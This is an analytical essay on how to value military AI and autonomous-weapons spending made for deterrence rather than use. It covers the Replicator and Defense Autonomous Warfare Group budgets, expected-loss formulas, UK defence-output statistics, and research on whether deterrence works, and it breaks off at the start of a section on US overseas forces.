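# Measuring the value of AI capabilities built for deterrence rather than use

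## Deterrence, use and hedging, and the AI programs in question

Deterrence is the effort to keep a rival from doing something by changing the consequences the rival expects. Governments and scholars developed the idea in most detail during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear forces in the hope of never firing them. Governments now spend on artificial intelligence partly for the same reason. They buy drones that steer themselves, models that can break into computer networks, and the chips and data centers these systems need. They justify part of this spending by saying it will discourage rivals from attacking.

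Purchases of this kind are hard to value. Most equipment leaves a record once people use it. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history by a former US deputy secretary of defense and her speechwriter, describes the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to its troops by the tens of thousands. Casualties among soldiers riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in the older Humvees. No one can make that comparison for an invasion that never happened. Ten quiet years may mean that the deterrent worked or that the rival never planned to attack.

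### Basic terms

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. A missile submarine hidden at sea, for example, can destroy an attacker's cities even after the attacker has wrecked every base on land. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. An army that expects to lose most of its landing ships crossing a strait has little reason to set out. Both depend on credibility, which is how strongly a rival believes the other side can and will carry out its threat. A threat to answer a fishing dispute with nuclear weapons has almost no credibility, because everyone can see that carrying it out would ruin the state that made it.

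A hedge is an investment that pays off only if an uncertain and unwelcome future arrives. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) contains a plain example, $18 billion for a stockpile of critical minerals that will earn its keep only if normal supplies fail. (The Department of War is a second name that the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025.)

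Valuing a deterrent or a hedge also requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the capability. To credit a border garrison with a decade of peace, an analyst has to judge whether the neighbor would have invaded an undefended border. The analyst must also consider opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people, chips and power. For example, in June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned that if Congress withheld extra money, the department might give up some of its expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap drones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

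### Two tests of purpose

A government can want the same system for three reasons: to use it, to deter rivals who see it, or to hedge against a future it hopes to avoid. Officials tend to combine these reasons when they ask for money, but an analyst has to separate them because each calls for different evidence. Performance data can resolve much about use but little about what a rival believes. Neither performance data nor evidence of a rival's beliefs helps much in estimating how likely the hedged-against future is.

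A system's value apart from deterrence is the amount the government would pay for it if no rival ever learned of it, because a rival cannot be deterred by a system it has never heard of. If a program costs $10 billion and the government would pay $6 billion for it in complete secrecy, deterrence must be worth at least $4 billion to justify the purchase.

*Would it be worth buying if war were certain?* In that case deterrence has failed, at least as a way of preventing the war, and the contingency the system was meant to hedge against has arrived. The system's remaining value depends on how well it performs in combat.

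A nuclear-armed submarine does badly on both questions, so it is a nearly pure deterrent. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $16.2 billion for the new Columbia class, part of $71.4 billion for nuclear forces that the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) justifies by the need "to maintain deterrence." The boats must hide their position, but a fleet whose existence was secret would not deter anyone. If nuclear war were certain, the submarines could still be used to retaliate and perhaps to help limit or end the fighting, but few governments would pay $16 billion a year for that alone.

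A drone swarm follows a different pattern. If war were certain, a commander would want the drones, and probably more of them. If the drones had to be kept secret, their value would depend on how likely war was. They would still reduce losses in a war, and surprise might make them more effective, but a buyer who thought war unlikely would pay only a small part of the price for that protection. Anything the buyer pays beyond that is for deterrence by denial.

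Secrecy often raises the value of a cyber-capable model, meaning one that can find and exploit flaws in software. The owner can use the model every day to repair its own systems and to spy on others, but a rival who learns of a particular intrusion can close the hole it came through. Such a model would also be useful in a war. Its deterrent value is a by-product of these uses and is hard to secure, since proving the capability may reveal flaws that a rival can then fix.

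The second question barely fits a national language model, which a country builds so that it does not have to rent one from abroad. Its sponsors usually worry that a foreign supplier will cut off service, which could happen in peacetime, so the question should be whether the model would be worth buying if the cut-off were certain. Many governments would say yes. If the model were kept secret, it would still have whatever value officials and firms get from using it. The model also has a small deterrent effect, because a supplier that knows its customer has a substitute gains less by threatening to withhold service.

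The two questions don't settle how to tell use from hedging. For that, an analyst has to look at what the system does on an ordinary peacetime day. A missile submarine patrols and waits, while a data center full of AI chips works all the time, and its owner can change the job within hours. This makes the largest single AI item in the Pentagon's 2027 request hard to classify. The request includes $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure," which covers government-owned computing, some contractor-run capacity, regional centers near the military's main commands, and small portable units for the field. A further $500 million would pay for projects in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The same hardware could plan a spare-parts order in the morning and support a network attack at night. Attributing the whole $46 billion and everything the computers do to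 deterrence would therefore overstate both its cost and its benefits.

### Replicator

The clearest attempt to buy autonomous systems as a deterrent began on August 28, 2023, when Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator Initiative. She wanted to field several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, the Pentagon's term for uncrewed craft cheap enough to lose, in 18 to 24 months. According to the US government broadcaster VOA, she said that "our goal is always to deter," and that Chinese leaders should wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day."

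Replicator was meant to deter mostly by denial. China's advantage was mass, which Hicks described as more ships, more missiles and more forces, and Replicator would counter it with large numbers of inexpensive machines. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that spreading combat power over many such machines makes it harder for an enemy to find and destroy, and that a cheap drone may force the enemy to fire an interceptor missile that costs far more. The cost-exchange ratio measures this second effect as the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. At a ratio of ten, China would have to spend ten dollars to offset each dollar the United States spent.

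Pentagon officials got the idea from Ukraine, which has used large numbers of cheap drones against a bigger Russian army. That experience is good evidence that such weapons help a defender fight, but much weaker evidence that they prevent wars. Ukraine built up its drone force mainly after the full-scale invasion began, and nobody knows whether Russia would have attacked if Ukraine had already had one.

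Hicks said at the launch that the department would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of War. The Pentagon later asked Congress for permission to move $300 million from other 2023 accounts, secured $200 million in the 2024 appropriations and requested $500 million for 2025. Some observers feared that the money would come from the budgets for munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles for the same Pacific theater, which would have weakened another deterrent.

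By August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands, according to a former defense official cited by the Congressional Research Service. The confirmed selections include the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles until it finds a target, several small reconnaissance and attack drones, and seven software companies to supply autonomy and control. Much of this is AI only in a modest sense. Swarming, in which the machines coordinate among themselves, would probably need further advances. It was also unclear whether small drones could cover Pacific distances or cope with the weather there. If they could not reach the fight, they would not reduce an attacker's chances of success.

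The Pentagon released little about the systems, citing security, and Hicks said it would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing." Members of Congress complained that they had too little information to judge the program. It is unclear whether Chinese planners had better sources.

Replicator missed its own delivery target, and its effect on Chinese decisions remains unknown. Hicks and Sherman defend it on other grounds, arguing that it showed how to move new technology through a slow bureaucracy and that its core intent, approach and funding outlived a change of president and party. Asked about Replicator in December 2025, the US commander in the Pacific began his answer with "It's alive," a line from a film comedy. But Hicks and Sherman helped run the program they are judging, and its survival inside the Pentagon is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders think.

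### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Trump administration split Replicator in two. The part for stopping small enemy drones went to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The rest went in 2025 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which concentrates on larger attack drones, while a companion effort, Drone Dominance, buys small ones in bulk.

The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000 percent according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. That percentage exaggerates the growth in activity, because the request includes many purchases that other offices used to make. Across the whole department, officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion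 for counter-drone work for 2026. The comparable 2027 total is about $74 billion, roughly four and a half times the combined 2026 request.

Nearly all of the DAWG money seems to correspond to a $53.6 billion line that the budget documents call Drone Dominance. The Department of War breaks that line down as follows.

| Purpose | Request, fiscal 2027 | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand signal | $16.85 billion | Uncrewed systems for air, land, sea surface and undersea |
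| Counter-drone defense | $14.40 billion | Fixed and mobile defenses, with protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50 billion | Software and interfaces that let machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | Operators, exercises, integration and upkeep |

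Less than a third of the $54.6 billion buys drones, and about 8 percent goes to the software that would make them act as a group. Counter-drone defenses would be worth having even if they were kept secret, because intruding drones are already a problem at American bases in peacetime. The logistics money is closer to a hedge against a long war far from home. An estimate of the cost of "AI deterrence" that used the whole amount would therefore include large sums with other purposes.

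Official reasons have shifted toward use since 2023, though they still include deterrence. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, Marks (2026), the group's director, told senators that the objective was to ensure American forces could "deter, and if necessary, defeat any adversary," and he spoke of imposing prohibitive costs on those who threaten US interests. But he spent more of his testimony on Russia's specialized drone unit and its effects on the battlefield. At the budget briefing in April 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney likewise pointed to Ukraine, and the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, called the teaming of crewed and uncrewed systems the future of combat. Readers can check these arguments from use against what drones have done in recent wars, but that evidence leaves open how much a visible drone force would affect a rival's decision to start a war.

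One small line in the Pentagon's request, however, is titled "AI-Enabled Deterrence." The Pentagon asked for $2.4 billion, said the money would accelerate disruptive capabilities, and classified the other details, so an outsider cannot apply either test to this line.

### The request in Congress

The administration put $1.1 trillion of its 2027 defense request in the base budget, which is funded through annual appropriations, the normal route for military spending. It put another $350 billion in reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) quotes Hurst's explanation that the department chose reconciliation for one-time increases and for more flexibility over when to commit the funds. The reconciliation request included the $46 billion for computing and almost all of the drone money.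 If the $53.6 billion line belongs wholly to DAWG, only about $1 billion of the group's request was in the base budget.

That choice put the program's funding at risk. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that by August 2026 three of the four congressional committees that handle defense spending had written their bills, and none had taken up the $350 billion. DAWG stood to lose more than any other account on its list. Republicans were discussing a smaller reconciliation bill with about $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions fired in that year's war with Iran.

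The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on June 24 by 34 votes to 27, with $1 billion for DAWG. Senate appropriators followed in November with a draft that moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the base budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the military services, and $2 billion more for the counter-drone task force. Either bill would give DAWG several times what it had in 2026. Even if the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of $1 billion in the base request, the total would be about 7 percent of the administration's request for DAWG.

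In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objects to the method of funding, so these cuts should not be read as a judgment on the worth of autonomous weapons. The committee wants drone programs to grow through steady annual funding and argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve that. It notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after passage, and that temporary funding bills do not extend programs paid for in this way. The 2025 law also makes oversight harder, because Congress passed it without the usual explanatory report tying each provision to a budget line. Outsiders therefore have less information for working out what the money bought.

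Still, the committees had to set priorities. The Senate draft has $47.2 billion for additional munitions and faster munitions production, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Recent fighting had depleted the missile stocks, and members could count the shortfall.

*Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the president pressed Republicans again on November 12 and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the sum a minimum. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" and that any smaller version would first have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). At the end of November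 2026 the full-year appropriation was still unfinished and the reconciliation bill had no clear path to passage, so most of the $54.6 billion remained a request.

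## The value of an attack that does not happen

A government thinking of spending tens of billions of dollars on autonomous weapons has to compare the price with the harm the weapons would prevent. Economists usually value a risk by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size. If a $400,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $400 a year, and halving the chance is worth $200 a year. The same arithmetic works for an attack on a country, but the chance and size of the loss are much harder to estimate. Insurers have records of millions of houses, while wars between major powers are rare and no two start from the same position.

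### The deterrence part and the use part

Let p0 be the yearly chance of attack without the capability, and L0 the loss that such an attack would cause. Let p1 and L1 be the chance and the loss with the capability in place. The capability reduces the expected yearly loss from p0·L0 to p1·L1, so its yearly gain is

p0·L0 − p1·L1

An analyst can rewrite this as

(p0 − p1)·L0 + p1·(L0 − L1)

The term (p0 − p1)·L0 is the deterrence part, the harm avoided because some attacks no longer happen. The term p1·(L0 − L1) is the use part, the harm avoided in attacks that happen anyway. The split follows an old distinction in strategy. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) treated deterring an attack and defending against one as separate ideas and looked for rational criteria for balancing them.

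To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a capability lowers the yearly chance of attack from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, and the loss if an attack occurs from $5 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Expected losses fall from $50 billion a year to $36 billion, a gain of $14 billion. Of that gain, $10 billion comes from deterrence (0.2 percent of $5 trillion) and $4 billion from use (0.8 percent of $500 billion).

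The line between the parts is slightly arbitrary. If no rival learned of the capability, the chance of attack would stay at 1 percent, but the capability would still save $500 billion in any attack. It would therefore be worth $5 billion a year while secret, and revealing it would add $9 billion. The total is $14 billion either way. Of this, $1 billion could go in either part, but not both, because it comes from attacks that the capability prevents and would also have made less costly.

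Either part can also be negative. A buildup that frightens a rival into striking early makes p1 higher than p0, and weapons that prolong a war can make L1 higher than L0.

Analysts know more about the use part. *Measuring Defence productivity* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2019), an article on work at the UK Ministry of Defence, describes two unknowns that match the two parts: how forces untested for decades would perform in a war, and how adversaries perceive those forces and react to them. The ministry runs wargames to estimate performance, though much uncertainty remains for the largest crises. Wargames help less with p0 − p1, because it depends on what a rival would have done if Britain had bought something else.

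The two probabilities also have to account for how other governments respond. In *Issues in Measuring Defence Output*, Ron Smith (2025) modeled a country's security as a function of the military capability of every country involved, with allies adding to it and adversaries subtracting from it. He pointed out that higher spending may not make a country safer if an enemy answers with a larger buildup, or if allies cut their own budgets because someone else is paying. So p1 should be the chance of attack after those responses, and p0 should be the chance without the new capability but with everything else the country already has, including its nuclear forces and alliances. That way, a new drone fleet is credited only with what it adds to existing defenses.

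The loss L0 includes deaths and injuries as well as destroyed property and lost production. In *Defence Output Measures* (2011), a study for Canada's defense research agency, the University of York economist Keith Hartley suggested valuing deaths the way transport planners do. The UK transport department valued a life at £1.57 million in 2009/10 prices, based on what people will pay to be safer on the roads. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would add £157 billion to L0. Hartley also proposed a "protection adjusted life year," modeled on the unit health economists use to compare treatments.

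### The break-even reduction

Since p0 − p1 is so hard to estimate, it can be more useful to calculate the break-even reduction, which is the fall in the yearly chance of attack at which a program just pays for itself. If deterrence is the only benefit, this equals the yearly cost divided by L0. For a program that costs $10 billion a year, with $5 trillion at stake, it is 0.2 percentage points, or one attack averted every 500 years on average. If the program also reduces the loss from an attack to $4.5 trillion, as in the example, the break-even reduction drops to about 0.11 points.

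This is close to Hartley's recommended starting point, which is to work out what defense costs and then ask whether it provides at least that much benefit. He wanted governments to ask this about small changes, such as a budget 10 percent larger or smaller, since few governments are deciding whether to have armed forces at all.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss, as these figures for a $10 billion program show.

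| Loss if the attack comes (L0) | Break-even reduction, deterrence alone | Share of a 1 percent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.0 percentage point | All of it |
| $5 trillion | 0.2 points | One-fifth |
| $20 trillion | 0.05 points | One-twentieth |

To be justified, the program would have to eliminate the risk of attack entirely if $1 trillion is at stake, but only a twentieth of it if $20 trillion is. An advocate can therefore make the case for the program by assuming a worse war, without presenting any evidence about the weapons.

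The same arithmetic sets an upper limit on the value of any deterrent. If the yearly risk of an attack is 1 percent and the loss would be $5 trillion, a perfect deterrent saves $50 billion a year. The Trump administration sought $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but that sum is not directly comparable with the yearly limit for deterring this one attack, because some of the money had other purposes and officials presented most of it as a one-time increase. The price of durable equipment should also be spread over its useful life, so $50 billion of drones that stay useful for five years cost about $10 billion a year, before interest and upkeep.

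A break-even figure is useful because it gives people who disagree about a program a specific number to argue over, though it cannot establish that the program achieves the reduction. A skeptic can more easily challenge the claim that drones remove a fifth of the yearly risk of a major war than the claim that they "strengthen deterrence."

### The full appraisal

A complete appraisal has three more terms:

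net value = (p0 − p1)·L0 + p1·(L0 − L1) + hedge value + spillovers − opportunity cost

Hedge value is the capability's value in bad futures other than the attack already counted, such as a supplier cutting off access to chips. Spillovers are benefits or losses to people outside the program. Opportunity cost replaces the program's price, so subtracting both would count the same resources twice.

Suppose the program in the example has a hedge value of $1 billion a year and spillovers of $0.5 billion, in addition to the $14 billion from deterrence and use. Its budget is $10 billion, but the engineers, chips and electricity it uses would have produced $13 billion of value elsewhere. The net value is 14 + 1 + 0.5 − 13, or $2.5 billion a year. If the chance of attack falls only to 0.9 percent instead of 0.8, the deterrence part drops to $5 billion and the use part rises to $4.5 billion, because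 more attacks still occur. The net value is then minus $2 billion. The two cases differ by only one-tenth of a percentage point in the chance of attack, which is far too small a difference for anyone to observe.

The formula also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $5 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $50 billion, though most people would consider the gamble worse. Households routinely pay more for insurance than the losses they expect, because a large loss hurts more than many small ones. A government that sees catastrophic war the same way should value avoiding it more highly than the formula does.

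### Why national accounts record only the cost

Official statisticians have mostly avoided estimating the value of prevented attacks. In the national accounts, the statistics behind gross domestic product, they have long set defense output equal to defense inputs. If the armed forces use 3 percent more labor, fuel and equipment than last year, the accounts show 3 percent more defense output.

Hartley traces this convention to the lack of a market price. Someone who buys a car shows that it is worth at least its price to them, but nobody buys a share of a submarine patrol. Toronto's air defense protects every resident, including those who would refuse to pay for it, so residents have a reason to understate what it is worth to them. This weakens another of Hartley's suggestions, to divide the cost by the population and ask whether citizens would willingly pay that much. For an American program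 that costs $10 billion a year, that is about $30 a person. Researchers could ask citizens in a survey, but respondents would know that their answers would not change their own protection.

Smith's *Issues in Measuring Defence Output* (2024) explains that until 1998 the UK accounts treated other public services the same way, assuming that the volume of government output equaled the volume of inputs. Statisticians then began counting activities, such as medical treatments, and a 2005 review by the economist Tony Atkinson sped up the change. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the UK accounts, still applied the old method to defense in *Public service productivity estimates* (2026), on the grounds that the service reaches the whole population instead of individuals. About a third of all UK public service output is measured this way. The convention is also international.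 A background paper from the UN Statistics Division on the 2025 revision of the world accounting standard describes more consistent use of the "sum-of-costs method" for services that have no market.

The convention is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but it leaves out the information an appraisal needs. Measured productivity cannot grow, because output is set equal to inputs. A drone that cannot cross the Pacific adds as much to the accounts as one that can, if they cost the same. Civil Service Quarterly calls the method unsatisfactory because it rates forces by their cost or headcount, regardless of their ability to fight or deter an attack.

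### Counting activities, capabilities or objectives

Statisticians who want to measure defence output directly have to decide what to count. In *Challenges of measuring defence output*, Smith discusses three candidates from a 2008 scoping paper: activities, capabilities and objectives.

Activities are the easiest to record. New Zealand's defense force reported in 1991 that its Skyhawk attack jets had fallen more than 400 hours short of their target of 3,760 flying hours. That shortfall does not show whether the country was less safe.

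In the scoping paper, the preferred measure was capabilities, meaning what forces are able to do. Britain moved in this direction in 1998, when it began to publish the operations its forces should be ready for, such as a crisis on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War requiring an armored division, 26 warships and more than 80 combat aircraft. Hartley regards such lists as better than counting soldiers, but the British list omitted the nuclear deterrent and the defense of the homeland. It also put no value on any capability, and nobody could add the items into a total. Even within one capability, the value of each part depends on the others. Smith cites a British defense secretary who said in 2022 that he had more F-35 fighters than pilots to fly them, so buying another aircraft would have added nothing.

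Objectives such as peace come closest to what citizens want, but they are the hardest to measure. The US Department of Defense reported that in 2010 it had fully met its goals for winning the nation's wars, but Hartley notes that the outcomes in Afghanistan and Iraq were still unknown at the time. He reviewed how the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and several European countries approached measuring and valuing defense output, and found that none had solved the problem.

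Smith thinks the problem is more than a lack of data. Doctors can estimate how many heart attacks a drug prevents by comparing many similar patients who took it with many who did not. An estimate of wars avoided is much more speculative. *Understanding the Value of Defence* (Black, Flint and colleagues, 2021), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence by the research institute RAND Europe, likewise says that no one can know exactly how an adversary would otherwise have acted.

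Measurement is also difficult because the work of armed forces keeps changing. Smith quotes a head of the British Army who said he had served in four armies, built in turn for the Cold War, for overseas interventions, for counter-insurgency and for large-scale war again. Each time the forces dropped old activities to learn new ones, an index of the old activities would have fallen even though everyone was fully occupied. An index of crewed aircraft would also fall if a military replaced them with drones.

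Ministry analysts settled for a narrower comparison of how the Royal Air Force and three other air forces used one type of military aircraft. They found that the RAF got more flying hours from each aircraft with less maintenance. Ratios like these help managers find waste, but they are not evidence of whether the aircraft deter anyone.

### The UK review of 2025

The most ambitious recent attempt to include deterrence in official statistics is the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). Britain's finance minister commissioned the review in 2023, and Smith wrote a background study for it. Defense makes up about a tenth of UK public services and is the largest service whose output is still assumed to equal its inputs.

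The reviewers first defined defense output as a weighted sum of active deployment and deterrence, but the weights caused problems. If deterrence has the higher weight, measured output falls when deterrence fails and the forces go to war. If deployment has the higher weight, measured output falls when the war ends and the troops return to deterring. Deployment can also strengthen deterrence by showing rivals what the forces can do, so adding the two may count some of the benefit twice.

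Deployment was also difficult to measure. A count of person-days in the field does not reflect improvements in equipment and tactics. The reviewers tried to correct for equipment by using the benefit-cost ratios in the business cases for large military projects. But these had no usable ratios, because the people who wrote them could not put a money value on the benefits.

To measure deterrence, the reviewers treated the armed forces as an insurance policy. The country's demand for insurance is the value of its assets multiplied by the probability of an attack and by the share of the assets that an average attack would destroy, or p·L in the notation used here. The supply of insurance is defense spending. Output is supply divided by demand, so it rises only when spending grows faster than the risk.

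The asset values came from the national accounts. The share destroyed had to be assumed constant because Britain had suffered no substantial physical attack for so long. The reviewers considered four sources for the probability of attack. They ruled out military intelligence because statisticians would probably not get access to it. The official national threat level mainly concerns terrorism and can stay at "severe" for years. Spending by hostile states produced wildly erratic results. Using it would also have contradicted the purpose of the exercise by assuming that a foreign military's output equals its inputs.

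They chose the Geopolitical Risk Index, which the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built by counting articles about wars, military buildups, nuclear threats and terrorism in ten American and British newspapers. The index is public, published regularly and consistent across countries. But it measures how much newspapers write about danger, including wars that have already begun, so it is a loose guide to the chance of an attack on Britain.

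The resulting series for defense output rose by about 60 index points between 2003 and 2008 and fell by about the same amount by 2015. The reviewers found the general path "broadly believable" but doubted that military output had changed so much.

The arithmetic explains much of the swing. Risk is in the denominator, so if spending and asset values are unchanged, a 37.5 percent fall in the risk index raises output from 100 to 160. The index for Britain peaked in 2003, the year of the invasion of Iraq. Measured output was therefore low in a year when Britain had sent about 45,000 personnel to fight, by Hartley's figures, and it rose as newspapers turned to other subjects. A rise in land and house prices would also lower measured defense output unless spending kept pace, and UK net worth more than tripled between 1997 and 2021.

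Smith called the risk index "rather spikey" and concluded that theory offers little help in defining defense output for national accounts.

The reviewers did not recommend the method for official use. Besides the implausible swings, they had unresolved questions about the concept and were waiting for better data. The Ministry of Defence was developing a measure of readiness, which combines how many platforms are available, what they can do and for how long. A later version of the formula multiplies spending by readiness, so an aircraft carrier stuck in port would count for less than one at sea. But the ministry does not plan a long historical series, and statisticians may see only the aggregate figures. The UK Statistics Authority therefore recommended further research.

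It did recommend better measures of inputs, and one of them exposed a weakness in the convention of setting output equal to inputs. When employers' pension contributions for military staff and civil servants rose, the statistics had recorded the extra cost as a larger volume of labor, and therefore as more defense output, although Britain was only paying more for pensions.

### Testing the insurance model

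Hartley suggests that spending by households and firms on insurance, alarms, guard dogs and security staff gives some idea of what people would pay for protection. But insurance only pays out after a burglary, while an alarm makes a burglary less likely and pays nothing if one happens. A missile submarine is more like the alarm, while drones do some of both.

The insurance model in the UK review counts extra spending as extra output even after a country has bought enough protection. If a government doubled a program from $10 billion to $20 billion a year and got no further reduction in risk or loss, the model would count twice as much output. With the budget as the opportunity cost, and without hedge value or spillovers, the appraisal formula gives the same $14 billion gain, but the net value falls from $4 billion to minus $6 billion. The UK Statistics Authority recognized this problem of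 over-insurance. National accounts count everything produced as output, useful or not, so by their rules the extra $10 billion belongs in the total. The reviewers thought its opportunity cost might justify a quality adjustment.

The reviewers also asked whether to invert the series. If spending falls relative to risk and no attack comes, the country has had the same peace for less money, which looks like higher productivity. They compared this to saving money by not insuring a house, which works in most years and occasionally ends in ruin. An inverted index would have given Britain a lower score for developing the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters shortly before the Second World War. The reviewers admitted that their model "has no place for an actualised attack." It compares spending with risk and does not measure whether the country was attacked or how well its forces then fought.

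The appraisal formula accounts for an attack in its use part, and it allows for a sound deterrent to fail. In the example, the capability leaves a 0.8 percent chance of attack each year, or about 18 percent over 25 years, compared with about 22 percent without it. Whether an attack occurs in that period would therefore be weak evidence of whether the money was well spent. It would take almost 1,500 years without an attack for that record to be 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

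The hardest problem is that any measure of current risk already includes the effect of existing deterrence. The reviewers described the value of deterrence as the *reduction* in the probability of attack, multiplied by the assets at stake and the share an attack would destroy, which matches (p0 − p1)·L0. But their formula and calculations use the probability itself. The probability that newspapers can write about is p1, the risk with the armed forces already in place, and nobody observes p0, the risk without them.

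In the worked example, a statistician using the observed risk would estimate the demand for insurance at 0.8 percent of $5 trillion, or $40 billion a year. Without the capability, the demand is $50 billion. A finance ministry that cut forces to match the lower figure could bring the old risk back. If the deterrent were perfect, the observed risk would be zero, and so would the model's estimate of the demand for deterrence.

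The index also cannot distinguish a rival that British forces have deterred from one that never intended to attack. In both cases newspapers report little danger and measured output rises. Allies also affect the result, because observed risk reflects all of NATO while the supply side of the model counts only British spending. If the United States withdrew forces from Europe and newspapers reported more danger, Britain's measured defense output would fall although its own forces had not changed.

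## Evidence on how much deterrents reduce the chance of war

Researchers can't observe p0 directly, so they compare places and periods with strong forces against others with weak ones. Governments bias this comparison by sending forces where they expect trouble. West Germany and South Korea hosted large American armies because war there seemed likely, so a simple count would make the armies appear to increase the danger. Potential attackers also bias it by choosing fights they expect to win. Attacks that leaders considered and dropped are missing from the count.

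### Successes and failures in crises

In the late 1980s, political scientists argued over how often deterrence works once a crisis has begun. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected cases in which one state threatened another and a third state came to the target's defense. They counted 34 successes in 58 cases, almost 60 percent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence, and counted at most two successes among them.

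Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence meant, as Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*. They disagreed about how to show that a state intended to attack. Huth and Russett accepted public statements and troop movements as signs that it might. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence that its leaders were serious, and they threw out most of the cases for lack of it. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) defended their findings as very robust and blamed much of the dispute on confused definitions. They also objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intentions without knowing how each crisis ended.

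Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal had raised a more basic objection in 1989. Case studies of crises start after someone has challenged the status quo, so they leave out every government that considered the other side's forces and decided against a challenge. Scholars call the prevention of such challenges general deterrence, as distinct from immediate deterrence, which is the attempt to stop an attack after a challenge.

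Fearon showed that the data can be misleading as well as incomplete, because a strong protector's threats can fail more often than a weak one's. Suppose 100 governments would each like to take something from a neighbor. Eighty would back down if they met resistance, and 20 want the prize enough to risk war. If the neighbor's protector looks weak, all 100 make a demand. If it then surprises them with a threat, the 80 retreat, and its threats have an 80 percent success rate. If the protector looks strong, only the 20 determined governments make a demand, and a threat might stop four of them. Its success rate is only 20 percent, even though it has prevented 80 crises and faces 16 wars instead of 20.

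Crisis records are distorted by a selection effect, because the choices that produce a crisis also influence its outcome. The effect depends on leaders being penalized for withdrawing threats. A leader who makes a public demand and then backs down looks foolish at home, so an opportunist that expects resistance does better to make no demand, which leaves mostly determined challengers in the record. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) concludes that the stronger a defender's interests appear before a crisis, the more often its threats should fail during one.

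The July 1914 crisis illustrates the argument. Austria's leaders expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilization was believable and changed nothing. German leaders thought British intervention less likely and discounted Britain's early warnings. Many historians think a stronger and earlier British signal might have held Germany back. That judgment is counterfactual, and Fearon's other evidence also comes from a few cases he read with the theory in mind. But his account does explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. They kept only cases with serious threats on both sides, which left them with the challengers that were hardest to stop.

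Later scholars tried to correct problems in the crisis research. Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, compiled a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985, counted compromise as midway between success and failure, and framed her hypotheses to correct for attackers' unobserved beliefs. Signorino and Tarar (2006) criticized the use of standard regression models, which assume that a factor such as military strength either raises the chance of war throughout its range or lowers it throughout. In their model of deterrence, many factors did neither. Even with these corrections, crisis data mainly concern immediate deterrence. A government deciding whether to buy a deterrent also needs to know how many crises it would prevent, and on Fearon's argument, crisis data can mislead about the direction of a deterrent's effect.

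### American forces overseas

In a RAND Corporation study sponsored by the US Army, *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020) looked at quiet years as well as crises. Their sample has 66,602 observations from 1950 to 2010, each covering one state's behavior toward another in one year. They included only pairs that could plausibly fight, such as neighbors, or a great power and a distant state. War occurred in 115 observations (0.17 percent), which is too few for detailed analysis, so they also counted lesser disputes, from threats and shows of force to border clashes.

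The United States tends to send troops where conflict is already likely, and the researchers adjusted for this in several ways. They left out forces in countries where the United States was already fighting. They matched each year's disputes with the forces present the year before, and they controlled for alliances, territorial claims and the military balance. They also estimated how likely each country was to host many American troops, given the threats it faced, and weighted the observations accordingly. These corrections work only for dangers that appear in the data. If Washington reinforced an ally because of a secret intelligence warning, the troops would still look less effective at preventing conflict than they were.

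The results differed sharply by type of force.

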